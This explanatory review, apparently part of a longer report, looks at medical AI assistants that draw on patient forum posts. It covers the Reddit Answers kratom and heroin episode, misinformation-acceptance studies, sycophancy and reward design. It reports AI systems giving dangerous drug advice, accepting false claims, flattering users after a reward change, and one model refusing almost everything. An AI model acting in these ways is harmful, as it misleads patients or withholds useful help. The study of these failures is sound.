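Reddit's AI tool, Reddit Answers, writes replies based on users' posts. In October 2025 someone reading a thread on r/FamilyMedicine in the Reddit app noticed that the app was suggesting related AI answers. One, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. Kratom is a plant extract that is illegal in some American states, and the FDA warns that it can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. It was also a strange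 suggestion for avoiding opioids, because its main active compounds act on the same receptors as opioids do.

Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* quotes a post by a healthcare worker who tested the tool. The worker reported that the first source it cited on chronic pain urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom. The worker also asked about medical uses of heroin. Gamereactor's *Reddit's AI chatbot suggests users try heroin* reported that one of the tool's replies pointed to a post whose author had written, "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances." The tool answered a question about fever in newborns with a mix of accurate and potentially dangerous advice.

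The person who wrote about heroin may have been describing their life honestly. Readers of the original thread could have seen what "those instances" were and how others responded. The same sentence reads like a recommendation when it appears as an answer to a medical question. The app also displayed the kratom advice on a page of a family medicine forum, where a reader might assume that the forum's members endorsed it.

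Moderators couldn't turn off Reddit Answers or flag a bad answer, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*. A moderator who would have deleted a member's comment recommending kratom couldn't remove the same advice from Reddit's own software.

Reddit responded by no longer showing related answers on sensitive topics beneath posts. It didn't let moderators turn the feature off, and it hadn't answered Engadget's question about which topics counted as sensitive by the time Engadget published its report. Reddit said the tool already excluded private, quarantined and adult communities, along with some mature topics. Such a filter covers whole communities and subjects, so it can miss a dangerous post in an ordinary forum. As far as the reports show, Reddit changed only where the answers appear and not how the tool chooses or summarises posts,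 so someone who asked it the same question directly could presumably still have got a similar reply.

### A doctor's answer with a patient's story

A safer design is to take the medical answer from professional material and use patients' posts only as examples. *Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant of this kind, CanAnswer, for people in China who want to learn about colorectal cancer. CanAnswer uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and four sets of material. Two come from Dingxiang Doctor, a site where doctors answer the public's questions, and the patient stories come from RED, the social network also known as Xiaohongshu.

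| Material | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a medical team wrote using 15 professional guidebooks | 24 questions and answers | Answering questions |
| Doctor-verified disease pages from Dingxiang Doctor | 2,048 questions and answers | Answering questions |
| Conversations between doctors and patients on Dingxiang Doctor | 400 conversations | Suggesting follow-up questions |
| Patients' posts from RED | 246 posts | Giving real-life examples |

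When someone asks a question, CanAnswer fetches the ten closest question-and-answer pairs from the first two sets and has GPT-4o write a reply from them. If the person then clicks for an example, GPT-4o picks one of nine categories, such as "rectal cancer" or "diagnosis and screening", and CanAnswer shows the post in that category that best matches the conversation. It appears in its original wording, with a warning that it is not scientifically verified. The posts never go into the medical answer, so a bad one can't change what the assistant says about treatment, though it can still mislead a reader.

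The researchers started with 1,961 posts. They ranked them in each category by total likes, comments, shares and saves, kept the top 30, and removed the remaining advertisements by hand. They cite earlier findings that more popular posts tend to be better. But on a health forum, ranking by popularity may select for dramatic stories, and nobody appears to have checked the final 246 posts for medical accuracy.

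Yuan and colleagues tested CanAnswer by asking 24 people who knew little about colorectal cancer to spend about half an hour learning about it. Half used CanAnswer, and the other half had the two websites, the medical team's 24 answers and an ordinary GPT-4o chat window. Afterwards, the CanAnswer group recalled more correct points (5.2 on average, compared with 3.3) and rated the information as more reliable (6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.2). On a 115-point knowledge test, however, the CanAnswer group averaged 103.8 and the other group 105.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups scored about 90%, which left little room for either to do better.

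The study can't show whether the patient stories helped, because the comparison group could also read posts on RED. The people who used CanAnswer credited its suggested follow-up questions and list of topics more than the stories. Of the few who commented on the stories, one felt more connected after reading them, three complained that they weren't relevant enough, and one wanted to contact the person who wrote a post but found no link. The researchers had removed names, images and links to protect the posters' privacy, so better attribution would have weakened that protection.

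Yuan and colleagues also interviewed six medical experts, though five of them were medical students with about a year of clinical experience. The sixth was a dentist with over 30 years' experience. The interviewees liked posts that described practical matters, such as finding a doctor or going through a colonoscopy. One thought that some posts had little to do with the question. All six wanted advertisements kept out, and they stressed that posts should encourage people to seek professional help. Some also worried about what would happen when CanAnswer's content contradicted a guideline.

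They disagreed about whether to show only stories with good outcomes. The dentist thought success stories would keep patients' spirits up and encourage them to pursue treatment. One of the students objected that patients might then "miss important truths". The student has the better argument, since showing only success stories would add to the selection bias and make every treatment seem to always work.

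The same student preferred posts that agreed with her own guidance to posts that might encourage patients to take over decisions about their treatment. Selecting posts this way may do little harm for colonoscopy, since patients and doctors mostly agree about how to prepare. For antidepressants, it could remove the most useful posts. Someone whose prescriber has suggested coming off them over four weeks would see only posts from people who managed it in that time. Yuan and colleagues propose instead that future systems add professional notes to patients' posts, so that readers see the story and the medical explanation together.

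### Labelling passages by type

Some researchers have tried to keep facts, advice and personal stories apart when they summarise a thread. Naik, Chandakacherla and colleagues (2024), in *No perspective, no perception!! Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization*, created a dataset for this called PUMA. It contains 3,167 health questions from Yahoo! Answers with 9,987 replies, all from October 2007 or earlier. Three annotators marked passages in the replies with one of five labels and then wrote a summary for each label that appeared in a thread:

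| Label | What it covers | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Factual statements about a condition, its symptoms or its diagnosis | 6,097 |
| Suggestion | Advice and possible courses of action | 5,176 |
| Experience | First-hand accounts, and opinions based on them | 1,790 |
| Cause | Reasons for a symptom or condition | 835 |
| Question | Questions back to the person who asked | 411 |

Only about one passage in eight describes an experience. Yahoo! Answers was open to anyone, so a forum for people with one condition would probably have a larger share of such passages.

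For the tapering question, labels could separate "I couldn't sleep for a week after halving my dose" from "nobody should halve their dose". But labels identify the kind of statement, not whether it is true, so "Withdrawal from paroxetine never lasts more than a week" would count as information. PLASMA, Naik and colleagues' summarising model, is instructed to summarise information in an educational tone, beginning "For information purposes", so it could make a stranger's false claim read like a patient information leaflet.

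The researchers dropped a sixth label, "treatment", to avoid passing on prescriptions from people without a medical licence. Passages about treatment can still count as suggestions, so dropping the label did not remove the advice.

Even summaries written by people can contain errors. In the example Naik and colleagues use to explain the task, someone with gallstones asks how to get rid of them without surgery. Two people reply that they have had gallbladder surgery and that it wasn't bad, and a third describes surgery for kidney stones. The annotators' summary of experiences begins, "Multiple people shared their experience of undergoing surgery to remove kidney stones," although only one person did. A reader with gallstones would miss that the other two had gallbladder surgery.

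*Overview of the PerAnsSumm 2025 Shared Task on Perspective-aware Healthcare Answer Summarization* (Agarwal, Akhtar and Yadav, 2025) describes a competition that used PUMA for training and 50 newly labelled threads for testing. Twenty-three teams took part. The winning team, WisPerMed, used DeepSeek-R1 to find and label passages and a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to write the summaries.

| What the score measures | WisPerMed | Best of any team |
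|---|---|---|
| Identifying which labels apply | 92.1 | 92.4 |
| Finding the right passages, with credit for partial overlap | 67.6 | 75.5 |
| Finding passages with exactly the right start and end | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| Similarity of summaries to human-written ones | 42.1 | 43.6 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 35.2 | 38.6 |
| Overall | 45.7 | 45.7 |

Models are therefore good at recognising that a thread contains personal experience but much worse at marking where it begins and ends. The exact-match score exaggerates this weakness, because a passage that is one word too long scores zero. But boundary errors can matter. In "I halved my dose and was fine, so you will be too", the writer reports an experience and then makes a prediction about somebody else. A model that labels the whole sentence as experience makes the prediction seem more credible than it is.

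Automated tools compute the factual consistency score by checking whether the source text supports the summary. They don't check whether the source is medically correct, so a faithful summary of bad advice can score well. *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025* (2025) describes the runner-up, which combined several models and finished only 0.2 points behind the winner.

Today's models would probably beat these scores. Researchers were still using PUMA in September 2026, when *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) had a model score every sentence from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a label. This could help with mixed sentences, which can score highly for two labels. But PUMA's material is nearly twenty years old, and a better score on it wouldn't show that patients make better decisions after reading the summaries.

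### How models judge a claim by its source

Models also respond to the style of the text they retrieve. Omar, Sorin and colleagues measured this in a February 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, testing 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. The models came from the GPT, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, and some had extra medical training, according to *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media*.

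*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a test that used three sets of text. For the first, the researchers took real hospital discharge notes, and two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each. For the second, physicians picked 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 posts on two public forums. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the third consisted of 300 short invented cases. The researchers asked each model whether the text contained anything medically incorrect or made up, and counted a false claim as "accepted" if the model did not object to it.

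With neutrally worded prompts, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports rates of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. More than half the models accepted at least some of the false recommendations in discharge notes, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus.

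GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false claims, the lowest rate of any model that gave usable answers. Several others, including Google's small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted between 60% and 63.6%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. Models with medical training did consistently worse than general ones, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and if the trend with size holds, the best current models probably accept fewer false claims than it did.

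Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that what matters for these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% doesn't fully support this, because the discharge notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Physicians wrote the false recommendations to blend into real notes. The Reddit posts included well-known myths, such as the benefits of putting garlic in the rectum, and a model's training data may contain many debunkings of them. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to how obviously false the claims were.

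The researchers' tests of wording are better evidence because they frame the same claims in different ways. Models were more likely to accept a claim if it came with confirmation from a senior clinician with long experience, or with a warning that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. For the Reddit posts, the senior clinician's endorsement made no real difference.

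This creates a risk for any system that summarises forum posts before a model uses them to answer. Slang, typing errors and a username in the original post suggest that a model should be careful, but a tidy summary removes them. If a model is more likely to accept claims that sound clinical, then rewriting "magnesium totally cured my zaps lol" as "magnesium supplementation may relieve withdrawal symptoms" could make the claim more convincing without adding any evidence. Omar and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could by giving a model the same claims before and after summarising.

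A second problem is that every item in the test contained misinformation, so a model could do well by doubting everything. MediPhi's score shows that a low acceptance rate can mean little. The 8.9% for Reddit posts may reflect good judgement, or a general distrust of forums that would also lead a model to reject a correct post about slow tapering. To tell which, researchers would need to test true and false claims in both styles. For example, they could write one accurate and one false statement about withdrawal, each as a forum post and as a discharge note, and check whether the model's verdict depends on accuracy or style.

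In a commentary on the study, the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko suggest training models on false health claims paired with an instruction to produce misinformation. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the model should then associate the false claims with that instruction and be more truthful without it. Omar and colleagues place more emphasis on checking claims against outside evidence, which a retrieval system can do if it also searches clinical sources.

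### Questions that assume a treatment works

People often build a belief into their question. Someone who asks "how much magnesium stops brain zaps?" assumes that magnesium stops them. This assumption affects which posts the system finds and how the model replies.

Suppose a forum has 50 posts from people who tried magnesium for withdrawal, and 30 of them (60%) say it helped. Of those 30, 24 mention the dose they took, because they want others to try it. Of the 20 who found it useless, only 4 mention a dose. A question about how much to take will match the 28 posts that mention a dose, and 24 of those (86%) are favourable. The search therefore makes a remedy with mixed reviews look close to reliable. This adds to any selection bias in who posted. Searching with "Did magnesium do anything for your withdrawal?" would probably retrieve a more even mixture.

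*When Helpfulness Backfires* found that language models don't reliably resist medical requests based on a false assumption, even when they know enough to recognise the error. It tested models using common drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. For example, a request might ask for a note telling people to avoid Tylenol and take acetaminophen instead. A model that knows the two are the same drug may still write the note. Scores on medical knowledge tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

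Omar and colleagues similarly found that models were more likely to agree with a false claim when the prompt included a statement like "I'm a senior clinician and I endorse this recommendation as valid". A patient can unintentionally apply the same kind of pressure by writing that her psychiatrist says four weeks is plenty, or that everyone in her group knows it takes two years.

Summaries can also repeat an assumption from the patient's question. The person with gallstones in Naik and colleagues' example had heard that they could be removed without surgery. One reply said that a low-fat diet might shrink the stones but made no promises, and another said that they don't really go away unless they pass naturally or a doctor removes them. The annotators' summary of suggestions nevertheless opens with the answer the person was hoping for, "To eliminate gallstones without surgery, a low-fat diet",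 and only later mentions that a procedure may be needed.

A developer can reduce these effects by having the system rewrite the question neutrally before it searches, and by searching for people who had the opposite experience. The assistant can also check the question's assumption against a clinical source before looking at any posts. For "how do I spread my taper over two years?", that would mean asking which drug the person takes and how long they have taken it.

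## Where patients and clinicians disagree about a good answer

Clinicians judge most medical assistants, either directly or through software that predicts their judgments. Patients would score some answers much higher than clinicians do and others much lower. Patients and other lay people often miss mistakes that a doctor would catch, but they can also be harsher than doctors, as people with cancer were in a large Chinese study.

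### Empathy as oncologists and patients saw it

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, collected 4,257 online consultations from 17 oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three oncologists and 20 patients in treatment for cancer rated both sets of replies. The researchers shuffled the replies and removed the chatbot's disclaimers to hide their source. They also separated requests for an explanation, such as what a scan result means, from requests for help with a treatment decision.

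| Replies rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy | Chatbot | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, rated by oncologists | 76% | 6% |
| Explanations, rated by patients | 57% | 62% |
| Treatment decisions, rated by oncologists | 47% | 30% |
| Treatment decisions, rated by patients | 17% | 70% |

The patients trusted the chatbot's replies about as much as the doctors' when someone wanted an explanation, but much less when someone had to choose a treatment. For treatment decisions, they rated 93% of the doctors' replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of the chatbot's. The oncologists rated 98% of the doctors' replies to the same questions fully accurate, and 97% of the chatbot's.

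Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists saw the chatbot's extra material, such as comforting words and reminders about check-ups, as empathy, while patients struggled to find the main point in long replies. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, however, patients asking about weight-loss surgery rated a model's answers as slightly too long and physicians' answers as rather too short, and found the model's answers more empathetic.

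Another possible reason is that many of the oncologists already knew the person writing to them, while GPT-4 had only the messages. When someone with a history of breast cancer reported persistent back pain, GPT-4 attributed it to the muscles and joints, whereas a doctor would have considered whether the cancer had spread. Another cancer patient could easily find such a reply cold as well as wrong.

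The patient panel was a small group of volunteers, and only two of them rated each consultation. Each member had to rate more than 400 consultations, so some ratings were probably hasty.

### Thirty questions from a medical forum

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' and lay people's ratings of newer models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the same 30 posts from AskDocs, and five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers.

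The physicians saw clear differences between the models. They rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and how urgently it told people to get care, and lowest for potential harm. The lay raters gave all three models similarly good marks. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. Lay people put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate.

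The study is too small to establish a trade-off between completeness and clarity, although the result for ChatGPT is easy to believe. A complete answer about tapering has to cover the drug, the length of treatment, how to measure small doses and how to tell withdrawal from relapse, which makes it much harder to follow than "halve it every two weeks". The lay raters were about 25 years old on average, and half were still studying for a first degree. Comparing five physician ratings with three lay ratings for each of three models gives 45 pairs, so about two would look significant by chance. The researchers also capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, which may have lowered its completeness ratings.

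Physicians rated accuracy, completeness and safety, while lay people rated whether an answer was easy to understand, trustworthy and possible to act on. Afolabi and colleagues describe the groups as "generally aligned", which is generous, given that one group saw differences between the models and the other saw almost none.

### Mistakes that lay people miss

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024) tested more directly whether patients notice bad advice. GPT-4 answered 100 questions that physicians had answered on a German site for the public. Sixty-four patients from a hospital and several medical practices rated both sets of answers, as did three specialists in each field. Both groups preferred GPT-4's answers to the physicians'.

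Sixteen of the chatbot's answers were each flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist. Specialists rated these answers 3.93 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.59 for the rest, but patients rated them no lower. Some of the problems were hard for anyone outside the field to spot. To notice one of them, a reader needed to know that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

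The researchers call this alarming, but for 15 of the 16 answers, two of the three specialists saw no danger either. The specialists also flagged potential harm more often in answers from the site's physicians (16.6% of judgements) than in GPT-4's (about 5%).

An older study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), used a much weaker model, GPT-3. Physicians sorted the model's answers into more and less accurate ones. The researchers then showed a mixture of these and doctors' answers to 96 members of the public, who had to imagine being the patient.

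| Public's rating | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The less accurate answers scored only slightly below the more accurate ones and at least as well as the doctors'. However, the physicians who sorted the answers by accuracy knew that an AI had written them. In a further experiment, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know it saw no significant difference. Some of the "less accurate" answers may therefore have been more accurate than the sorting suggested. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but that doesn't make lay readers better at spotting the ones that remain.

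### Replies that take the user's side

A reply can also do harm without getting a medical fact wrong. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers measured how much each reply soothed the person, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the person's own view of it.

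Suppose someone writes that their psychiatrist rushed their taper because he doesn't care about his patients. A model could soothe them ("That sounds exhausting"), reframe what happened ("He may not have realised how hard it would be"), or endorse their explanation ("He obviously doesn't care"). In the study, GPT-5.6 soothed more when given the role of a friend or a therapist than when given no role. It also endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, and did the opposite as a therapist.

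Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public looked at samples of these replies. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the majority of lay raters caught 18 (60%). Lay raters also found the replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for no role. A developer relying on their ratings would have no reason to choose the therapist's replies over the friend's.

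The trained raters also found endorsement hard to rate. Their agreement on it was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement can also be right. The woman in Coe's survey whose psychiatrist suggested a one-week taper had good reason to think the advice was poor, and an assistant should be able to tell her so. Chi and colleagues studied only the replies, so they don't know whether the friend's version left anyone worse off.

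### Questions that patients wrote

Patients can also decide what to test an assistant on. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), German patient organisations each chose the 20 most important questions about one of four diseases: lupus, myositis, Sjögren disease and systemic sclerosis. Three chatbots and Google's AI Overviews answered the questions. Five patients with the relevant disease ranked the answers to each question, and so did five rheumatologists.

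Patients and rheumatologists largely agreed. Patients ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first for 59% of answers and rheumatologists for 63%, and both groups most often ranked Google's summaries last. Google's summaries failed to answer 8 of the 80 questions, and each failure automatically counted as last place. The rheumatologists rated the answers as medically correct on the whole, so there were few serious errors for patients to miss, and the results don't show whether the two groups would agree about a bad answer.

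The most useful result may be how many of the questions that patient organisations considered most important are missing from European rheumatology guidelines. Kremer and colleagues left out myositis because it had no current guideline. Of the remaining 60 questions, the guidelines fully answered 15 and didn't address 29. They fully answered none of the questions about family planning, mental wellbeing or the disease's effect on daily life. A developer who took rubric criteria only from these guidelines would have no criteria for nearly half of the 60 questions.

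The organisations wrote only the questions. They would have had more influence over the scores if they had also been asked to write down what a good answer should contain.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) found that 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists both rated models' answers as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers. Despite these ratings, 74% of participants would rather get help from a human therapist than from a model.

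### How much each group agrees with itself

Some apparent disagreement between patients and clinicians is disagreement between individuals. In early work for *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 licensed mental health clinicians rated simulated chatbot conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. They agreed least about whether the chatbot had responded properly to a risk of suicide or self-harm.

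Kremer and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores have almost nothing in common. For one rheumatologist it was only 0.109, and for one patient it ranged from 0.068 to 0.204. Averaging several raters helps. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.109, the average of five rheumatologists' ratings has a reliability of 0.38. Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take about 33 rheumatologists. For endorsement in Chi and colleagues' study, one lay rater's reliability was 0.08, so the combined reliability of the three or so people who saw each reply was about 0.21. Reaching 0.8 would take 46 people. A gap between five doctors and ten lay people over a single answer is therefore very weak evidence that the two groups disagree, while a gap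 that persists across hundreds of answers, as in the cancer study, is much stronger evidence.

Clinicians' approval doesn't prove that an answer is good either. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated 100 answers to real clinical questions, and their satisfaction did not depend on whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant.

### Three causes of disagreement

When patients and clinicians do disagree about an answer, there are at least three possible causes.

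One reason for disagreement is that patients may not know enough to check an answer. A person with gallstones who doesn't know that large ones raise the risk of cancer won't notice when an answer leaves this out. A developer can reasonably overrule a patient's high rating if it depends on such a gap in knowledge.

Patients and clinicians can also disagree because they value different things. A psychiatrist might prefer a reply that explains every risk of stopping an antidepressant, while a patient who has just had a bad week wants to know what to do tonight. A preference for a shorter reply or a slower taper can be reasonable, so treating it as an error would be a mistake.

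The two causes can occur together. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) describes a study by Jang and colleagues in which autistic people preferred a chatbot's advice over a person's for communicating at work, because it was structured, earnest and convenient. Qualified practitioners worried that the advice could be misleading or harmful, and that it was often based on the assumption that the user wasn't autistic. The participants may have valued the format but missed a problem with the content. The practitioners' complaint also shows that relying on clinicians' judgment sometimes serves patients' interests better than relying on patients' own ratings.

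The third cause of disagreement is that patients know something clinicians don't. Someone who has tapered off paroxetine might mark down a plan because its last step needs a dose that no tablet provides, while a psychiatrist who has never had to measure such a dose may give it full marks.

Researchers can easily overlook this kind of knowledge if they take a clinician's answer as the standard. *Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2024) compared replies written by a doctor with replies from nine models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The replies were to Reddit users who had reported bad reactions to psychiatric drugs, including withdrawal. The models didn't differ significantly from the doctor in emotion or tone, but only 71% of the best model's suggestions for reducing harm matched the doctor's. Many of the suggestions that didn't match were general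 advice about diet and sleep, even though the drug was the problem.

The doctor's suggestions also scored higher for practicality, at 0.83 compared with 0.68 for the best model. But a model's practical suggestion earned credit only if it matched the doctor's reply, so a useful suggestion the doctor hadn't thought of earned none. This rule could not lower the doctor's score. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians might have accepted some of the unmatched suggestions. Patients might also have recognized some of them, but no patients judged the replies. The models are long out of date, and a newer study could fix the scoring by having people who have been through withdrawal review the unmatched suggestions.

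### How to tell the causes apart

A single round of ratings can't show why patients and clinicians disagree, because different causes can produce the same ratings. Suppose an assistant tells a long-term paroxetine user to halve the dose every two weeks and stop after the fourth cut. Psychiatrists give the answer 4 out of 5 on average, and people who have tapered give it 2. The patients may not know that some people manage this schedule, they may be unwilling to risk a bad month, or they may know from experience that the last step is too big.

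Researchers could find out by having everyone explain their rating, checking the explanations, and asking for a second rating after sharing what they found:

| Cause | What to share before the second rating | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can't check a fact | Give patients the fact and the evidence for it | Patients move towards clinicians |
| Patients know something clinicians don't | Give clinicians the patients' reason, once someone has verified it | Clinicians move towards patients |
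| Patients value something different | Give both groups all the verified facts | The gap remains |

In the paroxetine example, a pharmacist could confirm the available tablet sizes. If the psychiatrists then lowered their rating to 2.5, most of the gap would have come from something patients knew. If both groups read the same evidence and still gave 4 and 2, the gap would most likely come from a difference in how they weigh finishing quickly against having a bad month.

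The test needs a comparison group that rates the answers again without new information, to account for regression to the mean. Patients may also defer to a doctor, so the researchers should hide who supplied each fact. The person who verifies the reasons should not belong to either panel, because otherwise one group could persuade the other of something false. Where the facts are unsettled, as they are on tapering, any remaining disagreement could reflect different guesses about the risk as well as different values.

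None of the studies in this section ran such a test. Those that found patients missing errors mostly compared sets of ratings, so they can show that patients didn't react to a problem, but not how they would have reacted if someone had pointed it out.

### People with the condition and people imagining it

Many "patient" ratings come from people who don't have the condition in question. Chi et al. and Wang et al. recruited members of the public through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Shekar et al. asked participants to imagine having the problem, and acknowledge that this leaves out prior knowledge of a condition and any emotional stake in the answer. Even the German hospital patients rated questions from five branches of medicine, so most were probably reading about an illness they didn't have.

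People with the condition can tell whether advice is practical and whether it repeats something they tried years ago, so they are likely to judge it differently, but there is little direct evidence that they do. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), people tried a chatbot that screens for depression, and those who had previously received mental health treatment found its recommendations slightly less useful than other participants did. The two groups' ratings did not differ on how it handled sensitive topics or how comfortable they felt expressing themselves. A single difference among several ratings could be a coincidence.

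The people with cancer in Bai and colleagues' study were much more critical of a chatbot than the general raters in most other studies. Their experience of the disease may explain this, but they were also judging a different model, in a different country, against doctors who often knew their patients. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers would have to show the same answers to people with the condition, people without it, and clinicians.

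Experience didn't help Shulman and colleagues' participants spot AI-written replies, and people can't learn from it how often withdrawal is severe.

A panel recruited through a withdrawal group would also share the group's selection bias, and its ratings would favour slow tapers. The panel should therefore include people who stopped easily, whom a developer could find through pharmacies or GP records, and people still deciding whether to stop.

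## Methods for combining patient and clinical signals

A developer with ratings from both patients and clinicians needs a rule for cases where the two groups favour different answers. The rule can add the scores together or let patients choose among the answers that clinicians accept. A developer can also train the model on both goals at once, pool forum reports with trial results, or use each source only for the kind of statement it can support.

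### Adding up the scores

Suppose an assistant drafts three answers to the tapering question. Answer A repeats what the withdrawal group says and promises that a slow enough taper will prevent symptoms. Answer B describes the range of professional advice and explains why small doses can be hard to manage. Answer C gives accurate warnings and refers the person back to the prescriber. One reward model predicts how patients would score each answer from 0 to 1, and another predicts how clinicians would score it.

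If patients get a weight of w, the combined score is w × (patient score) + (1 − w) × (clinical score).

| Answer | Patient score | Clinical score | Combined, w = 0.3 | Combined, w = 0.5 | Combined, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.60 | **0.72** |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | **0.65** | 0.63 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.72** | 0.60 | 0.48 |

B beats C only if w is above 0.40, and beats A only if w is below about 0.57. Outside that fairly narrow range, the assistant gives an answer that one of the groups dislikes.

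A given weight is also hard to interpret, because two reward models may use different scales. If the patient model's scores were twice as large (1.8, 1.2 and 0.6), equal weights would pick A, with 1.05 against 0.95 for B, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Some reasonable compromises also can't win at any weight. If B scored 0.55 with both groups, its combined score would always be 0.55, while at least one of A and C would always score 0.60 or more.

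OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made at the same time, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

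OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response, released the update, and had to start withdrawing it three days later. Users' approval was part of both the training and the test, so the test was unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable. A medical assistant could have the same problem if its developer trained it on patients' ratings and then checked it mainly by asking patients whether they liked it.

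### Setting a clinical floor

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. A developer can apply the same idea to individual answers by discarding any whose clinical score is below a minimum, or floor, and choosing the remaining answer with the highest patient score. With a floor of 0.6, A is discarded and B is chosen over C because its patient score is 0.6 and C's is 0.3. Doubling every patient score would not change the choice, because only their order matters.

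The minimum score has to apply to each answer, not to the average. An assistant that scores 0.9 in 95 conversations and 0 in the other five has an average of 0.855, which looks safe even though five conversations were unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) recommends that developers who train on preferences also audit performance in uncommon cases with serious consequences.

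A floor on clinical approval is most harmful when the guideline is wrong. Suppose it is 2015, and clinicians who follow NICE's four-week advice give B only 0.4 because it mentions much longer tapers. Only C then passes, so the patients' scores have no effect. Lowering the floor to 0.3 doesn't help much, because A then passes too and wins on patient score. A single clinical approval score doesn't show whether an answer is dangerous or merely unorthodox.

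A better method is to set minimum safety rules for particular dangers. A developer could block any advice to stop a long-term antidepressant overnight and any answer that ignores a mention of suicide, whatever patients think of it. For other conflicts with a guideline, the developer could consider how certain the evidence is and whether the harm is reversible. On that basis, an assistant in 2010 would have refused to recommend vein surgery for MS, since the evidence was poor and an injury could be permanent. An assistant in 2015 could still have mentioned tapers longer than the four weeks NICE recommended, because that recommendation rested on little research in long-term users.

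Clinicians have the best claim to set such floors where the danger is well established, while patients should have a say in which risks an answer must mention, as under *Montgomery*. Who sits on the panel will affect the result. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) varied the raters, the rating scale and the method for handling disagreement, and found that these choices changed how the trained model behaved.

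Even a good panel can share its profession's mistakes. The developer should therefore keep a record of answers that patients rated highly but the floor blocked, and have people outside the panel review it regularly. In 2015, a record of many blocked answers about slow tapers would at least have given someone a reason to check NICE's evidence.

### Training on several goals

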